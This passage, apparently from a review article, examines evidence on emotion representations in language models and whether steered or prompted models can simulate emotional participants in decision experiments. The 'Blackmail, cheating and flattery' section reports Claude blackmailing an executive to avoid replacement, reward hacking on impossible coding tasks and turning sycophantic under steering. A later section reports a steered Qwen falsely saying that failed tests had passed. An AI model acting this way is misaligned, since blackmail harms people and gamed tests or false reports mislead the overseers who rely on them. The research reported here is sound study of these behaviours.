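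These correlations do little to show whether a model uses the vectors. Hollowell found a valence correlation of 0.48 in Gemma's initial lists of numbers, before any layer had processed them, and Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the arrangement surprising. For research on decisions, it matters more that the vectors separate fear from anger, which ratings of valence and arousal cannot do. When Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the 171 vectors into ten groups, "afraid" and "angry" were in different groups. But the groups are rough, with "disgusted" placed among the fears and "vengeful" in the same group as "proud".

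### Steering what Claude prefers

To test whether the vectors influence choices, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked Claude to choose between every pair, in both orders, and converted the 4,032 results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Activities tended to score higher when their descriptions activated the "blissful" vector more strongly (r = 0.71) and lower when they activated the "hostile" vector more strongly (r = −0.74).

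Correlations like these could arise because Claude prefers pleasant activities and pleasant activities also sound blissful. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore added emotion vectors, at strength 0.5, while the model processed the descriptions of half the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would be chosen 77% of the time after a 212-point gain and 15% of the time after a 303-point loss. Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering closely followed each vector's original correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

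The vectors seem to affect Claude's choices, but some of the 212 points may come from steering so strong that Claude no longer processed the options correctly. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to describe defrauding the elderly and added the "blissful" vector at strength 0.3, it called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference test, it wrote about spreading happiness and no longer mentioned fraud.

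The preference test also reveals little about discrete emotions. A vector's correlation with preference depended largely on the emotion's valence (r = 0.76), whereas the appraisal-tendency framework predicts that fear and anger will have different effects even though both are unpleasant. The steering applied only to the words describing an option, so it resembled integral emotion more than the sadness that people in the highlighter experiment carried over from a film.

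### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

In later experiments, Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude throughout a task, which is closer to incidental emotion. In one experiment, Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The experiment tests whether Claude resorts to blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version often recognized that it was being tested, which kept it from blackmailing anyone.

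Another experiment gave Claude seven coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. A model can report this or write code that passes the tests without solving the task, which is known as reward hacking. The table shows how often Claude used blackmail or reward hacking.

| Test | Steering strength | No steering | More "desperate" | Less "desperate" | More "calm" | Less "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
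| Blackmail | 0.05 | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Reward hacking, one task | 0.05 | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reward hacking, all seven tasks | 0.1 | no figure | about 70% | about 5% | about 10% | about 65% |

These effects are large even though the steering was much weaker than in the preference test. They also depend on more than valence, since steering toward either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. Anger had the most complicated effect, with the blackmail rate peaking at a strength of about 0.025 and then declining. At 0.1, Claude angrily revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. A researcher who tests only one strength could therefore conclude either that anger increases blackmail or that it reduces it. Steering away from "nervous" also increased blackmail, and Claude expressed fewer moral reservations.

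Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed unduly with the user, and subtracting them made it harsher. For example, Claude normally disagreed politely with a user who believed that their paintings predicted the future, but with "loving" added, it described the paintings as a gift. Adding "angry", "afraid" or "desperate" also made Claude harsher, but had mixed effects on sycophancy.

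Steering avoids the most obvious kind of demand effect because the prompt contains no instruction to act out an emotion. When Mozikov and colleagues told GPT-4 it was angry, it wrote about how anger might influence its choices and then decided what to do. By contrast, when Claude cheated under "desperate" steering in one of the coding tasks, its written reasoning stayed methodical and showed no sign of emotion. But the model may still be playing a part, because the "desperate" vector comes from stories about desperate characters and adding it may lead the model to continue as such a character would. Sofroniew and colleagues largely accept this. They think the vectors are part of the machinery a model uses to simulate characters, and that this machinery matters because the assistant is itself a character.

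The vectors may also capture something other than emotion. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) computed a direction from stories about everyday tasks going badly or well, written by models told not to use emotional words. On one impossible coding task, the Chinese open model Qwen3.6-27B cheated 97% of the time. Subtracting the direction at strength 0.25 cut this to 39%, a larger reduction than from subtracting desperation. Some of the "desperate" vector's effect in Claude might also reflect how badly the task was going. Emotion still seems to matter, because subtracting the component that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues identify as mood reduced cheating even more than subtracting the full direction.

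Their results also show the danger of steering too hard. At strength 0.5, Qwen stopped cheating altogether, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that the tests had passed, even right after a message that they had failed. The cheating rate does not count these false reports.

Steering experiments therefore need to compare an emotion vector with random directions, since any large enough change may disturb a model. Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues made this comparison in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), using two small Qwen models that classified text as positive or negative. On tweets, removing the emotion directions reduced accuracy by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing random directions with a similar-sized effect on activity. On film reviews, the extra loss was smaller and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They conclude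 that they have not established a specifically emotional mechanism. General disturbance is a less plausible explanation for Claude's behaviour, because the "desperate" and "calm" vectors had opposite effects at the same strength.

### Emotion circuits

Adding a vector changes a layer's activity but doesn't show which parts of the model normally produce the emotion. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked for those parts in LLaMA-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. They created 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and had the model respond to all 480 versions in each of six emotions, using instructions such as "Always reply in anger". For each version, they subtracted the model's average activity across the six emotions from its activity for each emotion, which left the part specific to that emotion.

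Within each layer, the researchers then ranked neurons (individual processing units) and attention heads (which bring in information from earlier tokens) by how much each contributed to an emotion. A few components accounted for most of the contribution. Switching off the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply weakened the emotion in the model's activity, and switching off up to 128 made little further difference. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect.

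Wang and colleagues combined the most important components across layers into an "emotion circuit" for each emotion. The circuits for different emotions shared few neurons but many attention heads. To induce an emotion, Wang and colleagues strengthened its circuit without any emotional instruction. On new scenarios, they compared this with ordinary steering and prompting, using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each reply had the right tone.

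| Method | Replies with the intended emotion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary steering | 91.22% |
| Prompting | 98.96% |
| Strengthening the circuit | 99.65% |

The circuit method beat ordinary steering mainly on surprise, where it raised the success rate from 67.71% to 100%. It beat a plain instruction by less than one percentage point, so the main reason to use it instead of an instruction is that it doesn't require changing the prompt.

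In a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary steering produced happiness and surprise more than 92% of the time, but anger, sadness, fear and disgust less than 5% of the time. Prompting produced all six emotions. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model resist negative emotions, but they did not test this. A researcher who steered this model towards anger and saw no change in its gambling could wrongly conclude that anger does not affect risk-taking.

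Tone is also an imperfect check on whether steering has worked. Wang and colleagues measured the style of replies no longer than two sentences, not decisions. Claude cheated while sounding composed when steered with a "desperate" vector, which shows that an emotion vector can change what a model does without changing how it sounds. A model may also sound furious but make the same choices as usual.

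### Emotions that last a moment

A person who watches a sad film is usually still somewhat sad a few minutes later, and experiments on incidental emotion depend on this. Sofroniew and colleagues found no comparable lasting state in Claude. The vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write. While Claude processes a user's message, that is often the user's emotion. At the token just before the reply, it is closer to the emotion of the reply. Activity at that token correlated at 0.87 with activity during the reply, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), if Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own at the end.

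Earlier events still affect how active an emotion is later in a conversation. In one test, a user said that their marriage had been going either well or badly, then described an anniversary party in identical words. In later layers, the "happy" vector remained more active during the party description if the user had said the marriage was going well. Attention makes this possible by letting the model retrieve information from earlier text when it becomes relevant, so the model can act consistently without keeping the emotion active all the time.

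Sofroniew and colleagues also searched directly for a lasting mood. They created dialogues in which a character felt one of 15 emotions but might hide it or talk about something else, and trained a classifier to identify the emotion from the model's activity. The classifier was right 71% to 83% of the time in four of the five types of dialogue. In the fifth, where the character discussed a neutral topic without expressing the emotion, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting mood may still exist in a form that these methods cannot detect.

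This is a problem for a simulated participant that is supposed to stay angry through a task. Suppose the prompt describes an infuriating betrayal and then offers a series of lotteries. The model can still refer back to the betrayal, but the anger may not be active when the model chooses. The lotteries resemble the neutral conversations in which the classifier did worst. If the model's choices don't change, the researcher cannot tell whether anger had no effect or was no longer active. Measuring the anger vector just before each choice would help distinguish the two, and could serve as a manipulation check without asking the model how it feels.

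Steering at every token with a constant α would keep the anger too steady, whereas a person's anger fades and may end sooner after an apology. Steering can also affect the wrong character, because the same vectors represent the emotions of anyone in the text. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "angry" vector to a prompt about how an unspecified man felt, Claude described his clenched fists and bared teeth, but when the prompt asked about Claude's own feelings, it replied that it was functioning properly. In an economic game, steering while the model processes the other player's message could therefore make that player seem angry. Restricting the steering to the simulated participant's reasoning and choices should reduce this risk.

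### Whether the vectors work like emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues describe Claude as having "functional emotions", meaning behaviour modelled on that of emotional people and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. They don't claim that Claude feels anything. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that even this description goes too far. They say that emotions have two functions: interpreting situations and reorganizing how the mind processes information in response. Their account doesn't require a body or conscious feeling.

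They accept that Claude partly meets the first requirement, because its vectors respond to the emotional significance of a conversation. But they object that the same event can frighten one person and excite another, and that brain imaging has not found a consistent pattern of activity for each emotion. To them, a consistent "fear" vector looks more like knowledge of the concept of fear than like fear itself.

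The comparison with brain imaging is weaker than it looks. Each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, so it captures what instances of an emotion share but reveals little about how much they vary. The Tylenol test also shows that the response depends on how the model interprets the situation, even when the user sees it differently. The point about individual differences is harder to answer. Sofroniew and colleagues did not test whether the same event activates different vectors when the assistant has different goals, as appraisal theory would predict, though that experiment would be fairly easy to run.

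The second requirement is harder to meet. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross argue that nothing similar happens in Claude, because the model runs the same fixed sequence of computations for every token. In their view, its emotion vectors influence the output much as any other feature of the context would.

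The evidence supports Goldenberg and Gross on duration, since Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting state. But Sofroniew and colleagues had already suggested in their original paper that persistence may be the wrong test for a model that can retrieve earlier information whenever it needs it. Goldenberg and Gross claim more about attention and speed than the evidence shows. The sequence of computations is fixed, but steering changes the model's internal activity, which affects what it attends to. A model can also decide sooner by writing less reasoning first. Researchers could measure attention and reasoning length under steering.

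*Breaking Bad*, which appeared five months after their reply, provides some relevant evidence. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues added the "task going badly" direction, Qwen gave up on honest solutions sooner, and when they subtracted it at moderate strength, Qwen kept trying for longer. In both cases, Qwen identified the tests as impossible, so the intervention seems to have changed its persistence but not its understanding. This resembles the shift in motivation that Goldenberg and Gross say is missing, but falls short of the sustained change across several processes that they require. A philosophical paper, *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), takes a middle position, arguing that current models have a limited but genuine functional organization of emotion, which should not be confused with a lasting emotional character.

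A simulated participant only has to make the choices an emotional person would make, so it does not have to meet Goldenberg and Gross's requirements. But their second requirement suggests where it might fail. If fear changes people's choices partly by narrowing their attention, a steered model might match them on a simple choice between a gamble and a sure sum, yet miss the effect when the important information is surrounded by distractions. An experiment could test this by varying the number of distractions for both people and steered models.

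## Measuring the feelings a model reports

Measuring an emotion vector requires access to a model's internals, so most researchers ask the model how it feels. Experiments on people often use such self-reports as a manipulation check, assuming that people know roughly what they are feeling and that their answers depend on it. Researchers cannot assume this of a model. If a model is told "you are angry" and then rates its anger at 9 out of 10, the rating shows only that it understood the prompt. A better check leaves the emotion's name out of the prompt, compares the ratings with those given after neutral text, and tests whether the intended emotion rose more than similar ones.

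Asking a model to report its feelings can also change what it does next, as it did in work on punishing unfair players. Researchers can avoid this by copying the conversation, then asking for the self-report in one copy and the decision in the other, which is impossible with a person.

### Questionnaires written for people

Researchers add up the ratings on a questionnaire's items on the assumption that the items measure the same underlying state, so the quirks of each one cancel out. The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), for example, lists ten pleasant feelings, such as "excited", and ten unpleasant ones, such as "afraid". Respondents rate each from 1 to 5, which gives a positive and a negative total, both between 10 and 50.

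*Emotionally Numb or Empathetic?* (Huang, Lam and colleagues, 2023) used PANAS in an early large comparison of models and people. It appeared at NeurIPS as *Apathetic or Empathetic?* (2024). Its test, EmotionBench, contains 428 situations that earlier psychology papers had used to provoke one of eight negative emotions. One of the guilt situations is breaking promises to one's children. Models completed PANAS once with no situation and again while imagining themselves in one, and the researchers collected 1,266 responses from people who did the same. The table gives the average totals, with the "after" figures calculated from the reported changes.

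| | Positive, before | Positive, after | Negative, before | Negative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.0 | 22.9 | 13.6 | 24.0 |
| Text-Davinci-003 | 47.7 | 26.2 | 25.9 | 37.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 26.3 | 26.5 |
| GPT-4 | 49.8 | 22.2 | 10.0 | 32.2 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 43.0 | 38.9 | 34.2 | 37.5 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 41.0 | 33.2 | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 48.2 | 23.5 | 33.0 | 36.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 31.9 | 21.1 | 10.0 | 29.3 |

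GPT-4's positive total started near the maximum. After the situations, it fell more than five times as much as people's did, but ended at nearly the same level. GPT-3.5's negative total was close to the human one after the situations, but it had been just as high before them. A researcher who looked only at the final ratings would have concluded that the situations upset GPT-3.5 about as much as they upset people.

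Averages also hide failures in particular situations. In one, someone buys an item and then learns that an acquaintance paid much less for it. People reported more negative feelings, while the models reported fewer, as someone pleased for the acquaintance might.

LLaMA-2 7B, which Huang and colleagues say had trouble following the instructions, reported strong pleasant and strong unpleasant feelings at the same time. This may mean it tended to give everything high ratings. Psychologists check for this tendency by including statements with opposite meanings, since nobody should agree with both. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, cites a comparison in which people's average agreement with statements worded one way correlated negatively with their agreement with statements worded the other way (−0.69 to −0.82). For language models, the correlation was positive (0.61 to 0.81).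 Response bias, a preference for certain answers regardless of the question, accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in models' answers and 9% to 16% in people's.

A common test of a questionnaire's quality is whether its items agree with one another, but this can miss the problem because a model that says yes to everything gives perfectly consistent answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which this happened with a personality questionnaire. It also cites evidence that models' answers become more socially desirable as they work through a questionnaire, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, apparently because they detect that they are being evaluated. If the same happens with emotions, a long questionnaire could make an angry model appear calm by the end.

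Some of the evidence is better. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a study that found a personality test reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. *MindShift* (2025) gave models the MMPI, a long clinical personality inventory, after prompts meant to shift their answers in a particular direction. The scores of large instruction-trained models moved in the intended direction at least 95% of the time, and the paper concludes that the test is valid for them. But a model could achieve this just by understanding the prompt and the questions, and a manipulation check has to rule out that explanation.

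Questions that don't mention feelings might get around this. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 eight such scales, one for each emotion. The anger scale includes the statement "Once in a while I can't control the urge to strike another person." Only the depression score changed significantly after the situations, and they conclude that the model could not connect one situation with another through the emotion they share. But many of these scales measure lasting tendencies, and a person who has just imagined arguing with a stubborn classmate may not feel any more prone to hitting people. The human volunteers completed only PANAS, so there is no way to know whether their scores on the other scales would have changed. An indirect scale is a good manipulation check only if the same situations are already known to change people's scores on it.

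### The same win, rated three ways

Many studies ask the model for a single number instead of giving it a long questionnaire, over which its answers can drift. This method assumes that the number means the same thing each time, but Marks and Vollberg (2026) found in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* that this is not true for some models.

Marks and Vollberg tested ten models, nine with post-training and one base model. They told each model that it would pick one of two shapes, with a 50% chance of winning (or losing) a stated amount and otherwise getting nothing. The model then rated how it would feel about the win or loss, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The amounts covered 20 gains and 20 losses, from £0.20 to £12. For each model and condition, they simulated 30 participants, each a separate series of runs with its own random ordering of questions. The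 base-model results came from an earlier dataset with 60 simulated participants per condition.

All nine post-trained models rated each amount alone, in a fresh prompt. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, also did the task in two other ways: with their own earlier answers in view, and with all 40 amounts in one list. Marks and Vollberg summarized the ratings with a power function,

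rating = β·x^ρ,

where x is the amount in pounds. They estimated β and ρ separately for gains and losses, and put a minus sign in front for losses. β is the strength of the rating for £1, and ρ describes how the rating grows with the amount. If ρ is 1, doubling the money doubles the rating. If ρ is close to 0, the amount hardly matters.

| Model | How it rated the amounts | β, gains | β, losses | ρ, gains | ρ, losses |
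|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Alone | 18.4 | 15.3 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Earlier answers in view | 11.0 | 12.5 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Kimi K2.5 | All together | 4.6 | 5.9 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano | Alone | 26.7 | 23.0 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 nano | Earlier answers in view | 20.8 | 16.2 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 nano | All together | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

ρ rose from about 0.16–0.20 when the models rated each amount alone to 0.87–0.98 when they rated the amounts together. Whatever the value of β, the rating for a £10 win is 10^ρ times the rating for a £1 win, which is about 1.5 times as high with ρ = 0.18 and about 9.5 times as high with ρ = 0.98. The level of the ratings also changed. GPT-5 nano rated a £1 win at about 27 when asked about it alone and at less than 2 when it was in the list.

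Across all nine post-trained models, ρ for amounts rated alone was between 0.01 and 0.37. People's sensitivity to money also diminishes as amounts grow, but much more gradually. A standard estimate of ρ for people is 0.88, though it comes from choices rather than ratings. The most extreme model was GPT-4o mini, whose fitted curve puts the pleasure of winning 20p at about 46 out of a possible 50, so larger wins can add only about 4 points.

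Marks and Vollberg suggest that a model rating one amount relies on a general association between winning and happiness, while a model that can see other amounts adjusts each rating to fit the rest. People do something similar when they compare options side by side. However, some of the effect may come from copying numbers rather than comparing feelings. With the full list, 25 of GPT-5 nano's 30 simulated participants rounded the amount and gave it back as the rating, such as +12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing it. Marks and Vollberg treat these ratings, which are linear, as legitimate.

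The list also changed the format of the answer. Showing the model its earlier answers gives the cleaner comparison, because the model still rated one amount at a time. In that condition, ρ rose only part of the way, and simulated participants varied a great deal. Some had nearly straight lines, while others jumped to a high rating for almost any amount.

If a model rates its mood, reads an upsetting story and rates its mood again in the same conversation, the difference may partly reflect the use of the first rating as a reference point for the second. Experimenters who use ratings as a manipulation check therefore need to ask the same questions in the same order in both the emotional and the neutral condition, with the same earlier ratings in view or none at all. Repeating the check with a different scale would also help. Marks and Vollberg did not do this, so some of the flattening they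 found may come from a scale that stops at 50.

### Bigger feelings about gains

People choosing between gambles usually give losses about twice the weight of gains. When people rate their feelings, the difference is weaker and less consistent, and in the human study on which Marks and Vollberg based their task, people rated gains and losses about equally strongly. But when the nine post-trained models rated amounts alone, β was higher for gains than for losses in eight of them, a pattern Marks and Vollberg call "silicon gain amplification". Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for example, gave wins of £6 to £12 the top rating of about 50, but losses of the same size only about −25. The exception, Llama 3.1 70B, rated losses more strongly below about £2 and gains more strongly above it.

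Post-training could contribute to the asymmetry, since raters tend to prefer cheerful replies, but the base model, Llama 3.1 405B, showed the same pattern without it. Because the base model had no post-training, the researchers gave it an unfinished sentence about how it would rate a win or loss and let it supply the number. Its average β was 36.9 for gains and 28.3 for losses, with ρ at about 0.07. This suggests that at least part of the asymmetry comes from the training text, and Marks and Vollberg point out that positive words are more common than negative ones across languages. They call the result preliminary. They tested the base model with an older prompt that did not state the 50% chance, and its provider withdrew it before they could repeat the test.

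The researchers repeated the main experiment with Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano in a more natural setting. The model sees in a trading app that a stock has risen or fallen by between 0.2% and 12%, but cannot remember whether it owns any. It rates how it would feel if it found out that it did. When the models rated each price change alone, ρ was 0.26 to 0.43, and they again rated gains more strongly than losses. When they could see their earlier ratings, ρ was 0.52 to 0.68, and when they saw the full list, it was 0.98 or 0.99. The difference between gains and losses was no longer significant in either of these conditions. The pattern was less consistent in the shape game, where Kimi K2.5 rated losses more strongly than gains when it saw the full list.

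### Do the ratings explain the choices?

If a model really valued gains more than losses, it should accept gambles that most people refuse. Marks and Vollberg had the models choose between 50:50 gambles and sure amounts, and estimated their loss aversion, λ. It ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 in people. The highest value came from Llama 4 Maverick, whose choices did not fit any of the money-based formulas well, and the next highest was 1.19. Most models tended to take the option with the higher expected value. In the trading version they almost always did, so only Kimi K2.5 with earlier ratings in view varied enough to estimate λ properly, at 1.007.

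Marks and Vollberg suggest that a model's reported feelings may be related to its decisions. A choice always involves comparing outcomes, and the asymmetry in the ratings also tended to shrink when the models could compare outcomes. Ratings and choices may therefore draw on the same values, with comparison changing both. If so, models differ from people, in whom comparison seems to bring out loss aversion.

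In a more direct test, Marks and Vollberg examined whether each simulated participant's ratings could predict its choices. They fitted two kinds of formula to the choices. One valued each option by the money involved, allowing for diminishing sensitivity and loss aversion, and the other by the feelings the same participant had reported. They compared the two using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. The informative condition is the one where the model could see its earlier ratings while choosing.

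For Kimi K2.5, the feelings formula explained choices in the shape game better than the money formula, by 408 points. But this comparison favored the feelings formula, which had a separate curve for each simulated participant while the money formula had one curve for all 30. When the money formula also had separate curves, it explained choices better, scoring 819 against 985 (lower is better). In the trading version, the feelings formula's lead over the shared money curve was not statistically significant. For GPT-5 nano, money explained choices better in both versions, whichever money formula the researchers used. Kimi K2.5's choices may have depended on the feelings it reported, or its simulated participants may just have had different attitudes to money that affected both their ratings and their choices.

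These ratings concern how an outcome would feel, whereas a manipulation check asks how the participant feels now, so the study does not directly test induced emotion. It still undermines the common inference that if a model's rating and choice both change, the feeling caused the change in choice. The evidence would be stronger if the size of the change in rating predicted the size of the change in choice better than the wording of the prompt did.

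### Valence and arousal

Some researchers ask for two ratings, valence and arousal, which assumes that these two numbers capture whatever matters for the decision. The question also needs careful wording, because it can easily measure something other than the model's own reported feelings. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) had models rate words for emotions on both scales, from −1 to +1, and averaged the answers to three versions of the question. This measures what a model knows about a word such as "anger", and the model could answer well regardless of its mood.

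*Machine individuality* (2026) adapted instructions from a human study and asked models how they felt while reading each word. The study's arousal scale runs from 1 for excited to 9 for calm. A model that treats higher numbers as more excitement would reverse its ratings, which testing a few obviously exciting or calming words first can reveal. Even when the question is about the model's own reaction, its answer can reflect what it has learned about how people usually react.

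Models' reports of arousal may be less reliable than their reports of valence, because arousal is hard to infer from text. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), an AI companion estimated people's feelings from their descriptions of everyday events. Its estimates correlated with the people's own ratings at 0.669 for valence but only 0.236 for arousal. A simpler method based on emotional words did worse, at 0.318 and 0.016. The companion was judging people's feelings, so the result doesn't directly show that models misreport their own. But people's writing seems to contain less information about arousal than about valence, and models learn from such writing.

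Researchers could not distinguish fear from anger using valence and arousal alone, even if the ratings were perfect. The valence and arousal checks in Ho and colleagues' gambling study can show that an emotional scene had an effect. To establish which emotion it produced, researchers need separate ratings for fear, anger and other candidates, as in the highlighter experiment. A third scale, dominance (the feeling of being in control), might also help, because a sense of control is one of the things that separates anger from fear in the appraisal-tendency framework. The AI companion's estimates of dominance correlated with people's own ratings at 0.538.

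### Picking the odd one out

Researchers can also show a model three things and ask which one differs most from the other two, instead of asking for numbers. *Multimodal large language models converge on the human-like geometry of abstract emotion* (Du, Lu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, December 2026) is the largest study of emotion to use this method. The researchers chose 2,180 short video clips to evoke a wide range of emotions. They gave the clips to Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, which can process video, and descriptions of the clips to Llama 3.1, a text-only model. In each trial, the model picked the clip whose emotional effect differed most from that of the other two. Together the models made more than 12 million of these judgements.

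An algorithm then gave each clip a position on a map with 30 dimensions, using the fact that clips which rarely get separated must be similar. Each position is a list of 30 numbers, none of them negative. For clips i, j and k with positions xᵢ, xⱼ and xₖ, the probability that the model treats i and j as the similar pair, and so picks k as the odd one out, is

P = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

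Suppose there are only two dimensions, which turn out to correspond to fear and amusement. A car crash is at (1.5, 0), a haunted house at (1, 0.2) and a clumsy puppy at (0, 1.5). The dot products are 1.5 for the crash and the house, 0 for the crash and the puppy, and 0.3 for the house and the puppy. The probability that the puppy is the odd one out is therefore 4.48 / (4.48 + 1 + 1.35), or about 66%. The algorithm adjusts all the positions until probabilities like this one match the model's choices as closely as possible.

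This avoids several of the faults described above. There is no scale on which answers can bunch up near the top, and a model cannot agree with everything. Every judgement is a comparison, so its meaning depends less on whether the model can see other answers. The researchers also don't have to decide in advance which emotions exist. In the news report *硅基生命？* ("Silicon-based life?", Zhao 2026), the lead researcher, Du Changde, argues that a model which labels or rates videos directly may just be repeating labels from its training.

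The method assumes that the order of the clips doesn't affect the model's choice. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that the video model tended to pick the last clip until the researchers rewrote the prompt. The method also assumes that the model compares emotions rather than subject matter, but it might group two clips of dogs because they both contain dogs. Learned labels can still affect the choices too. In the earlier version, the prompt told the model to describe its emotional response to each clip before choosing, so it could have put emotions into words and then compared the words.

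The maps resembled human ratings. Clips that evoke the same emotion formed clusters, as expected if emotions are distinct categories, but there were also gradual transitions between clusters, for instance from amusing clips to frightening ones. In the earlier version, the models' maps were simpler than the ones based on human ratings. Four or fewer of the 30 components per clip predicted a model's choices 95% to 99% as accurately as all 30 did, whereas the human maps needed six to ten. The researchers had built those human maps from judgements they simulated using old ratings. For the later version, 100 volunteers made about 30,000 real odd-one-out judgements, which the researchers compared with the choices of 17 models.

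Du and colleagues also compared the maps with brain scans of five people who had watched the same clips. For each small region of the brain, they checked whether clips close together on the map also produced similar patterns of activity. In regions involved in social and emotional processing, the video model's map matched brain activity as well as maps based on people's own ratings did, or better. The earlier version of the paper had claimed that the model's map was clearly better. The later version also compared the map with simpler descriptions of what the clips showed, what they were about and how much movement they contained. The map matched brain activity better than these descriptions did in higher-level regions, which makes it less likely that the model was only grouping clips by subject.

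The model's advantage in the brain comparison may come from the method rather than the model, so the result does not show that the model understands people's emotions better than they do. The human maps came from ratings, while the model's came from millions of similarity judgements, and 30,000 human judgements are too few to build an equally detailed map. Five people is also a small sample, although each watched all 2,180 clips.

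For research on decisions, the more basic limit is that the map describes the clips, not the state of whoever watched them. A film critic could sort frightening scenes from sad ones without feeling either emotion or betting any differently afterwards. Odd-one-out judgements can check the materials for an experiment, for example by confirming that a new story groups with known fear stories rather than anger stories. They do not establish that reading the story changes later behaviour, and the models in this study made no decisions that emotion might have swayed. A follow-up could show a model one clip before each of a series of gambles and test whether the clip's position on the map predicts the choice. It would also need a comparison set of clips on the same subjects but without the emotion.

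## Paying to punish unfairness

People sometimes pay to punish a stranger they see cheating another, even when they gain nothing, and researchers often attribute this to anger. Liu and colleagues used this behaviour to compare people and models on emotion that arises from the task itself. The models saw one player give another less than half of their joint earnings, rated their emotions, and decided whether to give up some of their own money to punish the first player.

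### One round of the game

In the third-party punishment game, Player 1 divides 30 points with Player 2, who must accept the split. The participant is Player 3, an observer who holds 10 points and, unlike the responder in the Ultimatum Game, has lost nothing. Suppose Player 1 keeps 20 points and gives away 10, and punishment costs 4 points in this round. If the observer accepts the split, the players finish with 20, 10 and 10 points. If the observer punishes, Player 1 finishes with 0, Player 2 still has 10 and the observer has 6. Player 2 gets no compensation, and every round has new players, so the observer can't benefit from a reputation for strictness and would never punish if they cared only about money.

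Each participant played 60 rounds, which combined six splits (from 15:15 to 20:10) with ten costs (from 0 to 9 points). They rated their valence and arousal (from −100 to +100) after seeing the split and again after choosing.

Liu and colleagues tested two ordinary models, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The main experiment had 1,017 human participants, and a follow-up had another 142. For each person in the main experiment, the researchers gave each model a profile with that person's age, gender and scores on five psychological scales, including one for sensitivity to injustice. This produced 4,068 simulated participants. People made only about 64,000 of the study's 796,100 decisions.

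### Punishment at the first sign of unfairness

People punished Player 1 in 35% of rounds, while o3-mini did so in 68%, DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, DeepSeek-V3 in 82% and GPT-3.5 in 86%.

Liu and colleagues also report these differences as odds ratios, one of which is wrong. The odds of punishing are the probability of punishing divided by the probability of accepting, and the odds ratio compares a model's odds with people's. It equals e raised to the power of the regression coefficient. GPT-3.5's coefficient is 3.55, which gives the reported ratio of 34.8. DeepSeek-V3's coefficient is 18.33, which gives a ratio of about 91 million, but Liu and colleagues report 8.4. Even the corrected ratio is less informative than the simple comparison of 82% with 35%. DeepSeek-V3 almost never punished an even split and almost always punished an uneven one, and this type of regression produces enormous coefficients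 when one variable predicts the outcome almost perfectly.

The next table shows how often each group punished when punishment was free and when it cost 9 of the observer's 10 points. The percentages are calculated from the study's regression coefficients.

| | 15:15, free | 16:14, free | 16:14, cost 9 | 20:10, free | 20:10, cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 39% | 9% | 84% | 32% |
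| GPT-3.5 | 42% | 70% | 89% | 99% | 99% |
| o3-mini | 1% | 99% | 35% | 100% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 98% | 85% | 99% | 90% |

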